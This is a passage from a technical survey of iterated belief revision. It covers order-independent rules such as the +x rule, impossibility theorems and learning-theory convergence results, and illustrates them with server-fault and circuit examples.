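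The order of reports should matter for belief update. For example, a server has a working disk if its disk fails and an engineer then replaces it, but not if the engineer replaces the disk first and the new one then fails.

However, update has its own difficulties over long sequences. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a book, a novel and a toy are all on the right side of a table. A robot is told to move the book or the novel to the left, and then to put the novel on the left. Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update allow the robot to stop believing that the toy is on the right, although neither instruction concerned the toy. Darwiche and Pearl's C1 would prevent this, but Guan and colleagues prove that C1 and C2 each conflict with the update postulates. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) had already found that this form of update depends on several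 strong assumptions, which may limit its use in AI.

The agent can instead include a time in each sentence. Delgrande and colleagues credit Friedman and Halpern with observing that revision needs sentences whose truth does not change, even though the world may change. "The disk is faulty at 9:00" and "the disk works at 10:00" can both be true. An agent that stores reports this way can use lexicographic revision and reach the same beliefs even if the 9:00 message arrives late, as long as all the timed reports are jointly consistent. To conclude anything about 11:00, it still needs an assumption about how long faults and repairs last.

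### Revising by all the reports together

If arrival order carries no information, the agent can keep its reports and work out its beliefs from the whole collection. Delgrande and colleagues give each report a reliability grade. In their system, a less reliable report never overturns a conclusion that the more reliable ones support, and the agent accepts every report if all of them are jointly consistent. Ordinary repeated revision is the special case in which newer reports always have higher grades.

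When no two reports have the same reliability grade, adding C2 to the main postulates leaves only one possible method. The agent starts with the most reliable report and works down the list, accepting each report that is consistent with those it has already accepted. Once the grades are fixed, the result no longer depends on when each report arrived. But the agent needs a source for the grades, and two conflicting reports may well deserve the same one.

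Delgrande, in *Revising by an Inconsistent Set of Formulas*, treats all the reports as equals and revises by the whole set at once. If the set is inconsistent, the agent finds every consistent part to which no other report in the set can be added without creating a contradiction. It then believes what is true in the most plausible worlds that fit at least one of these parts. For the reports "disk fault", "network fault" and "only one fault", these parts are the three pairs, which fit "both", "disk only" and "network only" respectively. The agent believes "network only" because its starting order ranks that as the most plausible of the three, whatever order the reports came in.

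This method gives up success, since the agent may reject a report that has just arrived. It also requires the agent to store every report and recompute its beliefs each time. Delgrande accepts that this takes a lot of storage and computation, and suggests that the agent occasionally compile its reports into a new epistemic state and start a fresh set. But the new set takes priority over the compiled one, so order matters again between batches. A set also does not record repetition, so a hundred independent reports of p have no more weight against one report of ¬p than a single report would.

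### Operators that give up success

*Improvement Operators* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2008) weakens the success postulate, which requires an agent to believe each new report. An improvement operator makes a report more plausible each time it arrives, but the agent need not believe it until it has arrived enough times. This suits a source that the agent trusts only partly.

Weakening success is not enough to make the result independent of order. Schwind and Konieczny examine three existing improvement operators and find that all of them depend on order. If an agent with no initial opinion hears p, p and then ¬p, it ends up with no opinion, but if it hears ¬p, p and then p, it ends up believing p. This happens because these operators store only a plausibility order. Once the p-worlds are above the others, a second report of p changes nothing, so a single report of ¬p cancels both.

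Schwind and Konieczny prove that no operator in a broad class of improvement-like operators can be order-independent if the epistemic state is only a plausibility order. Their example uses a language with one basic sentence, p. One report of p and five reports of p produce the same plausibility order, in which p is more plausible than ¬p. If a report of ¬p then arrives, the agent should have no opinion after one report of p but should still believe p after five. The plausibility order is the same in both cases, so the agent must store either the reports themselves or a number for each world.

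Schwind and Konieczny propose operators that merge the reports as if they were the opinions of equally credible people. In the simplest version, each world's rank is the number of reports that are false in it, and the agent believes what is true in all the worlds with the lowest rank. Other versions measure how far a world is from fitting each report, for example by counting the basic sentences that would have to change. All are order-independent, but only the simplest satisfies every postulate for improvement operators. The others violate the counterpart of C2, which Schwind and Konieczny are happy to give up because of the circuit with the adder and the multiplier.

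In their main example, Yuko asks her friends about two products. One friend recommends the first and another recommends the second. Six then advise against both, and two recommend both. "Both are good" contradicts six messages, "neither is good" contradicts four, and "only one is good" contradicts nine, whichever product that is. Yuko therefore believes that neither is good, and she would believe the same if the ten messages had arrived in any other order. Under the three older operators, the last two messages alone would have convinced her that both products are good.

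### The +x rule

The +x rule, which Schwind and colleagues define, generalises this count. Every world w has a rank κ(w), which is a whole number, and lower ranks are more plausible. The agent fixes a positive whole number x as the penalty for contradicting a report. When a report p arrives, the new rank κ′(w) is

- κ(w) if p is true in w
- κ(w) + x if p is false in w

As before, the agent believes what is true in all the worlds with the lowest rank. After each report, it may subtract the lowest rank from every rank, so that the most plausible worlds always have rank 0. Schwind and colleagues prove that this never changes the agent's current or later beliefs. If x is 1 and all worlds start with equal ranks, the rule is the same as Schwind and Konieczny's simplest operator.

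Order-independence follows at once. After n reports, the rank of a world is

κ<sub>n</sub>(w) = κ<sub>0</sub>(w) + x · c(w)

where κ<sub>0</sub>(w) is the starting rank and c(w) is the number of reports that are false in w. Rearranging the reports does not change that number. Every world therefore ends up with the same rank, and two agents with the same starting ranks and the same reports will also respond identically to whatever they hear next. Lexicographic revision does not guarantee this, even for compatible reports. The beliefs are always consistent too, because in a finite set of worlds at least one has the lowest rank.

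For the server agent, let x be 1 and let the starting ranks be 0, 1 and 2. A disk report adds 1 to "network only", a network report adds 1 to "disk only", and neither adds anything to "both".

| World | Start | One report of each kind | Two of each | Three of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Disk only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After three reports of each kind, "both" has the lowest rank, whichever of the 20 distinguishable orders the six reports arrive in.

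The table also shows what the agent loses by giving up success. After one report of each kind, it still believes "network only", although "both" is the only world that fits the two reports. After two of each, "network only" and "both" tie, so it has no opinion about the disk. With a larger penalty, the agent reaches "both" sooner. If x = 3, one report of each kind gives ranks of 3, 4 and 2, so the agent already believes "both". But no fixed penalty restores success in general. Even with x = 3, an agent that has heard two disk reports will not believe a denial if it hears only one.

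The order of reports matters in Jin and Thielscher's reinforcement revision because it also lowers the ranks of the worlds that fit a report, and how much it lowers them depends on what the agent has already heard. The +x rule leaves those ranks unchanged, so a given report always changes the gap between two worlds by the same amount.

Order-independence means only that rearranging the reports does not change the result. If a network delivers a message twice, the +x rule counts it twice, so an agent that needs protection against duplicates must detect and discard them. The rule also treats outdated and mistaken reports alike. Suppose 50 reports correctly announce a disk fault, and an engineer then replaces the disk just as the network fails. With x = 1 and the same starting ranks, the agent needs 50 reports that there is no disk fault before it believes them. This persistence is useful when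 the facts are fixed and some reports are false, and a convergence theorem for the rule relies on it. An agent that monitors a changing server, however, would need sentences that specify a time, or a form of update.

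## Impossibility results for repeated revision

Success, consistency and order-independence conflict, and since the 1980s logicians have found several other combinations of reasonable requirements that no revision rule can satisfy. A designer can usually avoid the conflict by giving up one assumption, so the proofs are useful mainly for showing what each assumption rules out.

### An agent that stores only its beliefs

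In the original AGM model, the result of a revision depends only on the current belief set and the new sentence. Two agents with the same beliefs must therefore respond to a report in the same way. Darwiche and Pearl first stated their postulates for revision of this kind. One of the postulates, C2, covers reports that contradict earlier ones. Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann then proved in *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* that C2 is inconsistent with the AGM postulates if revision depends only on the belief set and the new sentence.

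The server example is enough to show the conflict. Suppose one agent believes "network only" and another believes "disk only". Both hear that the server has both faults. Only one world fits this report, so the two agents now have the same belief set. They then hear that there is only one fault. Since this contradicts the first report, C2 requires each agent to believe what it would have believed after hearing only the second. The second report is compatible with each agent's original beliefs, so by Inclusion and Vacuity one agent must again believe "network only" and the other "disk only". But the agents had the same belief set before the second report, so if revision depends only on the belief set and the new report, they must end up with the same beliefs.

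Freund and Lehmann's own proof needs only Closure, Success, Inclusion and Vacuity, because its first input is a contradiction. Every agent that accepts a contradiction ends up with the same inconsistent belief set. The next input is a tautology, a sentence true in every world. By C2, each agent must then believe what it would have believed after the tautology alone, which by Inclusion and Vacuity is what it believed at the start. But all agents had the same belief set before the tautology, so they must all have started with the same beliefs, which is absurd. Banning contradictory inputs does not avoid the problem, since the server agents receive none.

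Darwiche and Pearl's solution was to let revision depend on the whole epistemic state. *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision* (Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki, 2008) describes a solution by Nayak, Pagnucco and Peppas in which the agent still revises a belief set, but its revision function can change after each report. The two solutions are much the same, since the agent now stores the extra information in the function.

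Freund and Lehmann kept the belief set and replaced C2 with a weaker postulate. If two agents both believe that p is false, they must have identical beliefs after revising by p. This is consistent with the AGM postulates and implies C1, C3 and C4, but it has a serious drawback. If a chemist and a historian both wrongly believed that a printer had paper, they would have to agree about everything after finding the tray empty. Freund and Lehmann expected readers to dislike the postulate at first, and concluded that the AGM framework is probably the wrong one for studying repeated revision.

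*Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* (Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta, 1999) offers a more attractive way to keep the belief set. The agent has a fixed table of how far each world seems from every other. When a report arrives, the agent selects, from the worlds where the report is true, those closest to the worlds it previously thought possible. This satisfies the AGM postulates when there are finitely many worlds. It also requires the agent to store less. With 64 worlds, the agent needs at most 4,096 distances, whereas an arbitrary AGM rule needs a separate plausibility order for each of about 18 quintillion possible belief sets.

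However, such an agent can violate C2. This happens to the agent that started with "network only" if the distance between two worlds is the number of basic sentences on which they differ. The agent hears that there are two faults, then that there is only one. Because "network only" and "disk only" are equally close to "both", it no longer has an opinion about which part is faulty, although it suspected the network before the mistaken report. Lehmann and colleagues accept that in many AI applications an agent's history should influence its later revisions.

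### Beliefs about what the agent would believe

If an agent treats conditionals such as "if the disk is fine, then the network is at fault" like its other beliefs, it can't use them to store how it would revise its beliefs. Peter Gärdenfors proved this in a theorem published in 1986.

The theorem uses the Ramsey test, an idea that goes back to a footnote by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. An agent accepts "if p, then q" exactly when it would believe q after revising by p. In symbols, with p > q for the conditional:

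p > q ∈ K if and only if q ∈ K ∗ p

This conditional is stronger than "p is false or q is true". Someone who believes that a shop is open also believes "there is no strike or the shop is open", but may expect the shop to close if there is a strike.

Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* sets out the theorem's other assumptions. Two are Success and Consistency. A third, Preservation, is the part of Vacuity that requires an agent to keep all its beliefs when a new sentence is compatible with them. The last assumption excludes trivial cases by requiring two sentences and three consistent belief sets that are related as in Lindström's example about the weather in two Swedish towns. One agent has learned only that it is raining in Uppsala, another has learned only that it is snowing in Lund, and a third has learned both. The third agent therefore believes everything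 the other two believe.

The Ramsey test implies that Cilla still believes everything Anna or Bo believes after all three hear the same report. Suppose Anna would believe q after hearing p. By the Ramsey test, she already accepts "if p, then q". Cilla believes everything Anna believes, so she accepts this conditional too. By the Ramsey test again, Cilla would also believe q after hearing p. The same argument applies to Bo's beliefs.

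Suppose all three now hear a report that it is not both raining in Uppsala and snowing in Lund. The report is compatible with what Anna believes, so by Preservation she still believes that it is raining in Uppsala. For the same reason, Bo still believes that it is snowing in Lund. Cilla must then believe both, and by Success she must also believe the report. Her beliefs are now inconsistent, which violates Consistency because her earlier beliefs and the report were each consistent.

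Gärdenfors concluded that one must give up either the Ramsey test or Preservation. The philosopher Isaac Levi instead rejected the assumption that conditionals of this kind can belong to a belief set, because he held that they are neither true nor false. *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* develops a related solution, in which conditionals do not describe the world and serve only for drawing inferences, so both the Ramsey test and Preservation hold.

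Lindström keeps the view that conditionals are true or false, but argues that their meaning depends on the beliefs of the person who uses them. For example, someone who knows only that Bizet was French can correctly say that if Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French, while someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian can correctly say that if they were compatriots, Bizet was Italian. Lindström proves that Success, Consistency, Preservation and a Ramsey test adapted to this view can all hold together. His approach also handles conditionals within conditionals, which Levi's version of the test does not.

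In all these solutions except Gärdenfors's own, the proof fails because Cilla need not accept all of Anna's conditionals, even though she believes all of Anna's facts. Anna accepts "if it is not both, then it is raining in Uppsala" because she has no opinion about Lund. Once she learns that it is snowing there, she may have to drop this conditional, even though she gives up no fact. In another of Lindström's examples, someone believes that an old oak will survive a storm until they learn that the tree has termites.

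The theorem is therefore not a problem for an agent that derives its conditionals from a plausibility order. The proof that such an agent stays consistent covers only sentences that are true or false at each world. Booth and Chandler similarly keep an agent's conditional beliefs in a separate set, which they derive from its revision rule with the Ramsey test. But an agent that stores conditionals as ordinary entries in a belief base must recheck them whenever it learns a new fact, even one that contradicts nothing it has stored.

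### Protecting unrelated beliefs

In 1999, Rohit Parikh proposed a postulate that a report about one subject should not change beliefs about another. Suppose an agent's belief set follows from two sentences, x and y, that share no vocabulary, and a report uses only the vocabulary of x. The agent must then keep exactly the beliefs it had in the vocabulary of y.

This postulate is compatible with the AGM postulates, but Peppas and colleagues proved that adding any one of C1 to C4 makes the combination inconsistent. Their proof used three basic sentences and one belief set. *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2020) extended the result to every belief set that splits into two parts with no common vocabulary.

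The circuit example that Konieczny and Pino Pérez used as an objection to C2 also proves that C2 conflicts with Parikh's postulate. The engineer receives a report that the adder doesn't work. The report doesn't mention the multiplier, so Parikh's postulate requires the engineer to keep believing that the multiplier works, but C2 requires the engineer to stop believing it.

To show the conflict with the other three postulates, suppose a second engineer starts with this plausibility order:

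1. both parts work
2. only the multiplier is faulty
3. only the adder is faulty
4. both parts are faulty

The engineer hears that exactly one part is faulty and concludes that it is the multiplier. The engineer then hears in a second report that the adder is faulty. Together, the reports imply that the multiplier works. But the belief that the multiplier is faulty shares no vocabulary with the second report, so Parikh's postulate requires the engineer to keep it. The engineer ends up believing that both parts are faulty and that the first report was false.

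C3 and C4 both forbid this. The adder report alone would have led the engineer to believe that exactly one part was faulty, so C3 requires the engineer to keep this belief and C4 forbids rejecting it. C1 also conflicts with Parikh's postulate if the first report is instead "at least one part is faulty", which the adder report entails. C1 then requires the same beliefs as after the adder report alone, including that the multiplier works, while Parikh's postulate again requires the engineer to believe that the multiplier is faulty.

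In the second engineer's case, Parikh's postulate seems clearly wrong. The engineer blamed the multiplier only because something had to be faulty and the adder seemed less likely to be the faulty part. The resulting belief set contains "the multiplier is faulty" and "the adder works" but does not record that they are connected, just as Abe's and Bob's common belief set did not show which beliefs they had inferred. Two beliefs can depend on each other without sharing any vocabulary. In the first engineer's case, however, the intuitive answer favours Parikh's postulate and counts against C2, unless "both parts work" is one indivisible piece of information.

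Letting revision depend on epistemic states resolved Freund and Lehmann's contradiction, but Peppas and colleagues point out that it does not resolve this one. According to Aravanis and colleagues, the conflict with C2 arises in every epistemic state whose belief set splits in this way. The conflict with the other three arises only in some of these states, such as the second engineer's. Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision all satisfy C1 to C4, so none of them always protects unrelated beliefs in Parikh's sense. The distance rule that counts differing basic sentences satisfies Parikh's postulate but violates C2.

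Peppas and colleagues thought that belief revision needs both relevance and repeated revision, but they did not know how to change the postulates to reconcile them. *Incorporating Relevance in Epistemic States in Belief Revision*, a later paper by Delgrande and Peppas, treats relevance as specific to each subject area instead of defining it by vocabulary, and includes statements about relevance in the agent's epistemic state. Although someone has to supply these statements, the approach fits the circuit examples well, because whether the adder matters to the multiplier depends on what the engineer knows about the fault.

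### Why an agent cannot return to ignorance

Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, asks which plausibility orders an agent can reach if it may receive any sequence of consistent reports, whereas postulates constrain what happens when a particular report arrives. One of these orders is complete ignorance, in which all worlds tie and the agent believes only logical truths.

Liberatore proves that an agent cannot return to complete ignorance if its rule satisfies success and leaves the order unchanged when the input is a tautology. Suppose a report p did take the agent to complete ignorance. Every world would then be among the most plausible. By success, p is true in all the most plausible worlds, so p would be a tautology. But a tautology leaves the order unchanged, so the agent must have been completely ignorant already. Since no single report can take an agent from any other order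 to complete ignorance, no sequence of reports can.

Every rule that satisfies the AGM postulates and C1 meets both assumptions, because all worlds fit a tautology and C1 keeps the order among worlds that fit the input. An agent that uses such a rule can lose its opinion on a particular question, but it cannot lose all of its opinions. To be able to start again, the agent needs a separate operation, such as contraction or a reset.

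A rule can also reach ignorance if it violates one of the two assumptions. Radical revision violates success because it treats the least plausible worlds as impossible. If a report fits only one of them, all worlds become equally plausible. For example, if the server agent ranks "both" last and receives a report that there are two faults, it ends up with no opinion about anything, including the report. Liberatore also considers a version of natural revision that violates the other assumption, where revising by a tautology erases the whole order. This version can turn any order into any other, but Liberatore suspects that it is artificial because its definition needs a special case.

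Some revision rules never create new ties between worlds. Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision are examples, because they can split groups of tied worlds but never merge them. The server agent starts with no ties, so under any of these three rules it always has exactly one most plausible world and can never suspend judgement about either fault.

The AGM postulates and C1 to C4 do not impose this restriction. Reinforcement revision satisfies them all, but in the earlier example, a disk report of strength 2 makes "network only" and "both" tie.

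Liberatore compares ten rules, including these four:

- Very radical revision keeps the worlds that fit the report in their old order and makes all other worlds tie below them.
- Full meet revision moves the most plausible worlds that fit the report to the top and makes all other worlds tie.
- Severe revision moves the same worlds to the top and makes the others that ranked at least as high tie with one another. It has moderate, deep and plain variants, which differ in the worlds they move or merge.
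- Radical revision is like very radical revision, except that it treats the least plausible worlds as impossible.

The table shows what each rule can achieve with a suitable sequence of reports, in a language with at least two basic sentences.

| Rule | Learn any order from complete ignorance | Reverse any order | Make any two worlds equally plausible | Return to complete ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
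| Natural, lexicographic, restrained | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Very radical, severe, moderate severe, deep severe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full meet, plain severe | No | No | Yes | No |
| Radical | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The proof for natural revision gives a method for teaching an agent any order. The teacher reports the groups of tied worlds one at a time, starting with the group that should end up at the bottom. Each report moves its group to the top. To teach a completely ignorant agent the order "network only", "disk only", "both", the teacher reports "both", then "disk only", then "network only". To reverse an existing order, the teacher reports its groups from the top down. Lexicographic and restrained revision give the same results as natural revision here, because all the worlds that fit each report are already tied when the agent receives it.

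An agent using full meet revision cannot learn the server agent's order, because full meet revision never leaves more than two levels of plausibility. An agent that starts from complete ignorance cannot learn it by radical revision either, because radical revision never turns an order with one or two levels into one with three.

Very radical revision can reach every order except complete ignorance. The first report singles out one world and makes all the others tie, and the following reports build the new order. The same sequence works from any starting order, so a teacher can use it to bring any two agents into complete agreement. But the agents lose everything they had learned, even if the new order differs only slightly from the old one. Liberatore notes that an agent can also overcome the limitations of individual rules by combining them. An agent that can use both lexicographic and full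 meet revision can reach every order except complete ignorance.

The table shows only that a suitable sequence of reports exists. Natural revision can learn any order when a cooperative teacher chooses the reports, but it can still fail to find the truth from ordinary true reports.

### Rules that can simulate any computer

The AGM postulates and C1 to C4 allow revision rules of unlimited complexity. In *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally*, Sauerwald and Beierle (2022) prove that for every Turing machine there is a revision rule that satisfies these postulates and simulates the machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed program and an unlimited tape for storing symbols. Turing machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

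Two basic sentences, which give four possible worlds, are enough for this encoding. Each world's rank is a whole number with no upper limit, and the postulates constrain only the order of the worlds, not the distance between their ranks. A single rank can therefore encode the entire tape, and the rule can change that rank as the program requires.

A simplified construction, which is not Sauerwald and Beierle's own, shows why the postulates do not prevent this. The four worlds, a, b, c and d, start in that order. The rank of d encodes everything about the machine's current situation. The agent alternately receives the reports "the actual world is a or c" and "the actual world is b or c".

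- After "a or c", the rule moves a to the top and updates the rank of d by one step of the machine's program. While the machine is running, b stays above c. Once the machine has halted, c moves above b.
- After "b or c", the rule moves whichever of b and c ranks higher to the top. The agent therefore believes b while the machine is running and c once it has halted.

The first report fits c but not b, so the postulates allow c to overtake b but don't require it. Natural revision would leave c where it is, and lexicographic revision would move it ahead of b. This rule chooses between them based on d's rank. World d stays last throughout, so changing its rank never changes the order. For any other report or starting order, the rule can follow lexicographic revision.

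Although Sauerwald and Beierle do not state this, one can infer that no general procedure can decide, for every such rule, starting state and repeating sequence of reports, whether the agent will ever reach a given belief set. If such a procedure existed, one could use it to decide whether the agent in the construction above will ever believe c, and therefore whether the machine ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all machines. The argument needs only one revision rule, because some Turing machines can simulate all others. The starting rank of d then encodes the program to run.

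This result shows that the postulates exclude little, but it does not make the familiar rules unpredictable. Nobody would choose the rule above for how it treats evidence. Sauerwald and Beierle suggest that belief change should have limited computational power in some cases, such as models of human reasoning, and they leave open which further postulates would ensure this.

### Why a finite agent must settle or cycle

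The simulation needs infinitely many epistemic states, but an agent whose whole state is a plausibility order over finitely many worlds has only finitely many. Three worlds have 13 possible orders, counting those with ties, and four worlds have 75.

Suppose such an agent receives a fixed sequence of m reports repeatedly, and let N be the number of possible orders. The agent's next order depends only on its current order and its position in the sequence. There are N × m combinations of order and position, so one must recur within the first N × m reports. From then on, the agent repeats the same cycle of changes forever. Its beliefs either have settled and stay the same throughout the cycle, or keep changing in the same pattern. Running the rule until a combination recurs shows which of these happens.

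For the server agent and two alternating reports, this takes at most 26 reports, and far fewer in practice. In this example, the disk report and the network report alternate, starting with the disk.

| Reports received | Order under natural revision | Order under lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | network only, disk only, both | network only, disk only, both |
| 1 | disk only, network only, both | disk only, both, network only |
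| 2 | network only, disk only, both | both, network only, disk only |
| 3 | disk only, network only, both | both, disk only, network only |
| 4 | network only, disk only, both | both, network only, disk only |

Under natural revision, the agent keeps switching between the two single-fault diagnoses. Under lexicographic revision, it settles on "both" after two reports, although the other two worlds keep swapping places in its plausibility ranking.

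The argument assumes that the rule is deterministic, that the agent stores only the order, and that the reports repeat. If the reports follow an irregular pattern, an agent that always believes the latest report will change its beliefs in the same pattern.

Under the +x rule, an agent's beliefs eventually settle or cycle when a sequence of reports repeats, even though ranks can grow forever. Unlimited ranks are therefore not enough to make an agent unpredictable. Each pass through the sequence adds a fixed amount to each world's rank, and this amount can differ between worlds. After enough passes, only the worlds with the smallest increase can be the most plausible. The differences among their ranks at any given position in the sequence are the same on every pass, so the beliefs at that position are the same too.

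Every physical computer has finite memory, so the finite argument also applies to any deterministic program whose inputs repeat, provided that its memory counts as part of its state. But the guarantee quickly becomes useless in practice. Even without ties, 64 worlds can be ordered in more than 10<sup>89</sup> ways, so the proof allows an agent to keep revising its beliefs for longer than anyone could observe.

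## Convergence theorems when every report is true

An agent's beliefs may settle on something false. Under natural revision they may not settle at all, as in the example of the alternating server reports, even though both reports can be true. Learning theory studies which methods are sure to reach the truth. Even in the most favourable case, where every report is true, the outcome depends on the agent's revision rule and starting plausibility order.

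### Settling on the truth without knowing it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) traces the field to work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963 and Mark Gold in 1967. Its opening example is an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all are black. An ornithologist who concludes from the first black raven that all ravens are black, and keeps this belief until a raven of another colour turns up, will reach the right answer whether or not all ravens are black. A more cautious ornithologist, who believes only what the observations logically imply, will never conclude that all ravens are black, even if they are.

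The bolder ornithologist never knows that the search is over, because the next raven could always be white. In William James's phrase, "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. Identification in the limit applies the same standard to whole worlds, so the agent's beliefs must settle on the actual world, but the agent need not know when they have.

Baltag and colleagues make this precise with a set of worlds and a list of sentences that the agent could observe. Both may be infinite, as long as their members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. No two worlds make exactly the same observable sentences true. The agent receives an endless stream of these sentences, in any order and with any repetitions. The stream must be sound and complete, meaning that it contains no false sentences and every true observable one.

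Even under these conditions, a complete stream may never report that something is false. Suppose the server agent can observe only "there is a disk fault" and "there is a network fault". If only the disk is faulty, the agent receives repeated reports of the disk fault but never a report that the network is fine.

### Which sets of worlds are learnable

A set of worlds is learnable if some method can identify every world in it in the limit. Not every set is learnable. Suppose a machine prints numbered tickets and either stops eventually or goes on forever. Each report has the form "the machine has printed ticket 7", so there is never a report that the machine has stopped.

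To learn that the machine never stops, an agent must come to believe this after finitely many reports. Suppose it does, and then hears only repetitions of old reports. If the agent keeps its belief however many repetitions it hears, it will be wrong forever when the machine has stopped. If enough repetitions would change its mind, a stream from a machine that never stops can include enough of them before each new ticket to make the agent change its mind infinitely often. So no method can learn every world in this set.

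The general test uses an idea that Dana Angluin introduced in 1980. Let O<sub>s</sub> be the set of observable sentences that are true in world s. A tell-tale for s is a set D<sub>s</sub> of observable sentences that meets three conditions:

- D<sub>s</sub> is finite.
- Every sentence in D<sub>s</sub> is true in s.
- No other world t satisfies both D<sub>s</sub> ⊆ O<sub>t</sub> and O<sub>t</sub> ⊆ O<sub>s</sub>.

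The last condition lets the agent safely conclude s once it has received every sentence in D<sub>s</sub>. If the actual world were a world t that broke the condition, every report would also be true in s, so the agent would never receive evidence against s.

Baltag and colleagues prove that a set of worlds is learnable if and only if every world in it has a tell-tale. The world in which the ticket machine never stops has none, because any finite list of tickets also fits a machine that stopped after the highest number on the list. If there are only finitely many worlds, each one has a tell-tale. The tell-tale for a world s needs only one observable sentence for each rival world whose true observable sentences are all true in s, and that sentence must be true in s and false in the rival. For "disk only", the disk report is enough, and for "both", the tell-tale consists of both reports.

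### From tell-tales to a starting order

Baltag and colleagues call a revision rule universal if every learnable set of worlds has some starting order from which the rule identifies every world in the set. They prove that conditioning and lexicographic revision are both universal.

The proof builds the starting order from the tell-tales. In outline, it ranks each world s above every other world that fits the tell-tale of s. "Both" fits the tell-tales of "disk only" and "network only", so it goes below them. Neither single-fault world fits the tell-tale of "both", so the rule never requires "both" to rank above either of them. The two single-fault worlds can go in either order.

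If the tell-tales are badly chosen, two worlds might each fit the other's tell-tale, and the recipe would then rank each above the other. To prevent this, Baltag and colleagues number the worlds and enlarge the tell-tales. Whenever a world t with a lower number than s fits the tell-tale of s, they add to that tell-tale a sentence that is true in s and false in t, if there is one. This adds only finitely many sentences to each tell-tale.

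Longer cycles are also impossible. Suppose there were a cycle of worlds in which each fits the tell-tale of the one before it. If everything observable in one of these worlds is also true in the next, removing the first of the two still leaves a cycle. After all such removals, every step leads to a higher-numbered world, which is impossible in a cycle. The removals cannot shrink a cycle to a single world, because the third tell-tale condition rules out a two-world cycle in which everything observable in one world is also true in the other. The recipe may leave some pairs of worlds unranked, but one can fill in the gaps to get a single order without ties.

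Suppose an agent starts with this order and uses conditioning, and s is the actual world. All the sentences in the tell-tale of s eventually arrive. Every other world that remains then fits this tell-tale and so ranks below s. Later reports are true in s and cannot delete it, so the agent believes s from then on. Lexicographic revision produces the same beliefs, by the earlier result on jointly consistent reports.

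With a poor starting order, conditioning and lexicographic revision can both fail to reach the truth. If the server agent ranks "both" first and only the disk is faulty, it will believe in two faults forever, because every disk report also fits "both". Baccini, Christoff and colleagues prove in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) that a starting order works for conditioning exactly when it works for lexicographic revision. An order that compares all worlds works if and only if every world s has a finite set of observable sentences, all true in s, such that any other world fitting them all is strictly less plausible than s.

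The guarantee therefore applies to an agent whose designer knows the possible worlds well enough to rank them suitably. The theorem shows that such a ranking exists, but it doesn't provide a method for finding tell-tales in a practical problem.

### When no world can be the most plausible

Some learnable sets require a very unusual starting order. Suppose a program contains an unknown number of errors, and reviewers report only upper limits, such as "there are at most 40 errors". They eventually report every true upper limit. An agent can easily learn this set of worlds by believing that the number of errors equals the lowest limit it has heard.

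Suppose the agent starts with an ordinary plausibility order, in which some number is the most plausible, say 5. If the program actually has 12 errors, every report will be "at most 12" or a higher limit. All of these are true if there are 5 errors, so the agent already believes each report when it arrives. A rule that leaves beliefs unchanged in such cases, as all the AGM rules do, will never move the agent from 5. The same can happen with any starting number, because the program might have more errors than that.

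To learn the number of errors by conditioning, the agent must rank 1 error as more plausible than 0, 2 as more plausible than 1, and so on without end, so no world is most plausible at the start. Once a report rules out everything above 40, 40 becomes the most plausible number, and each lower limit moves the agent's belief down until it reaches the truth. Baltag and colleagues prove that if a rule has the agent keep its beliefs whenever it receives a report it already believes, the rule can be universal only if it allows starting orders with no most plausible world.

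This makes the agent's beliefs jointly inconsistent until the first report arrives. Baltag and colleagues define belief for such orders as truth in all worlds from some level of plausibility upwards. The agent therefore starts out believing that there is more than 1 error, more than 2, and so on for every number. Any finite set of these beliefs is consistent, but no world makes all of them true. The earlier proof that an agent's beliefs stay consistent does not apply to this starting point because it assumes that some world is most plausible.

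The problem disappears if there are only finitely many worlds, or if the agent can observe the denial of every observable sentence, for example if the reviewers also report lower limits such as "there are more than 11 errors". Conditioning and lexicographic revision then converge from any order that has no ties and puts only finitely many worlds above each world. Each world above the actual one differs from it in some observable respect, and once the reports have covered these differences, the actual world is at the top.

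This guarantee depends on ranking detailed possibilities and not just the hypotheses of interest, as another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates. Its two rival hypotheses are that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black. An inquirer who believes the first and waits for observations to contradict it will wait forever, since any finite number of black swans could be exceptions. For an agent that ranks worlds, each world is a complete sequence of colours, which a single observation can contradict. The agent discards contradicted sequences until it eventually reaches the actual one, and with it the right hypothesis.

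### Why natural revision fails on the server

Natural revision is not universal, and the server's three possible worlds provide a counterexample. The observable sentences are again the two fault reports, without their denials. Natural revision can learn this set of worlds only if there is a single starting order from which the agent can identify each of the three.

Suppose only the disk is faulty. Every report is then "there is a disk fault", which fits the worlds "disk only" and "both". If the agent starts with "both" above "disk only", the first report moves "both" to the top, where it stays. If the two worlds start tied, they rise together and remain tied. To identify "disk only", the agent must start with it ranked strictly above "both". The same argument applies to "network only", so "both" must start last.

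Now suppose both parts are faulty. If the agent ranks "both" last, each report moves the matching single-fault world to the top, as in the earlier server example, so the agent never believes the truth. If the two reports alternate, it switches between "disk only" and "network only" forever. If the network report arrives once and all later reports concern the disk, it settles on "disk only", which is false. In both cases, every report is true and the agent's beliefs are consistent at every step.

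The proof also applies to restrained revision. That rule differs from natural revision only by breaking ties, and breaking a tie involving "both" would not help the agent identify the single faults.

Lexicographic revision succeeds with the same order that makes natural revision fail. If only the disk is faulty, the first report puts "disk only" at the top, and it stays there after every later report. If both parts are faulty, the agent settles on "both" once it has heard each report, as it did when the reports alternated.

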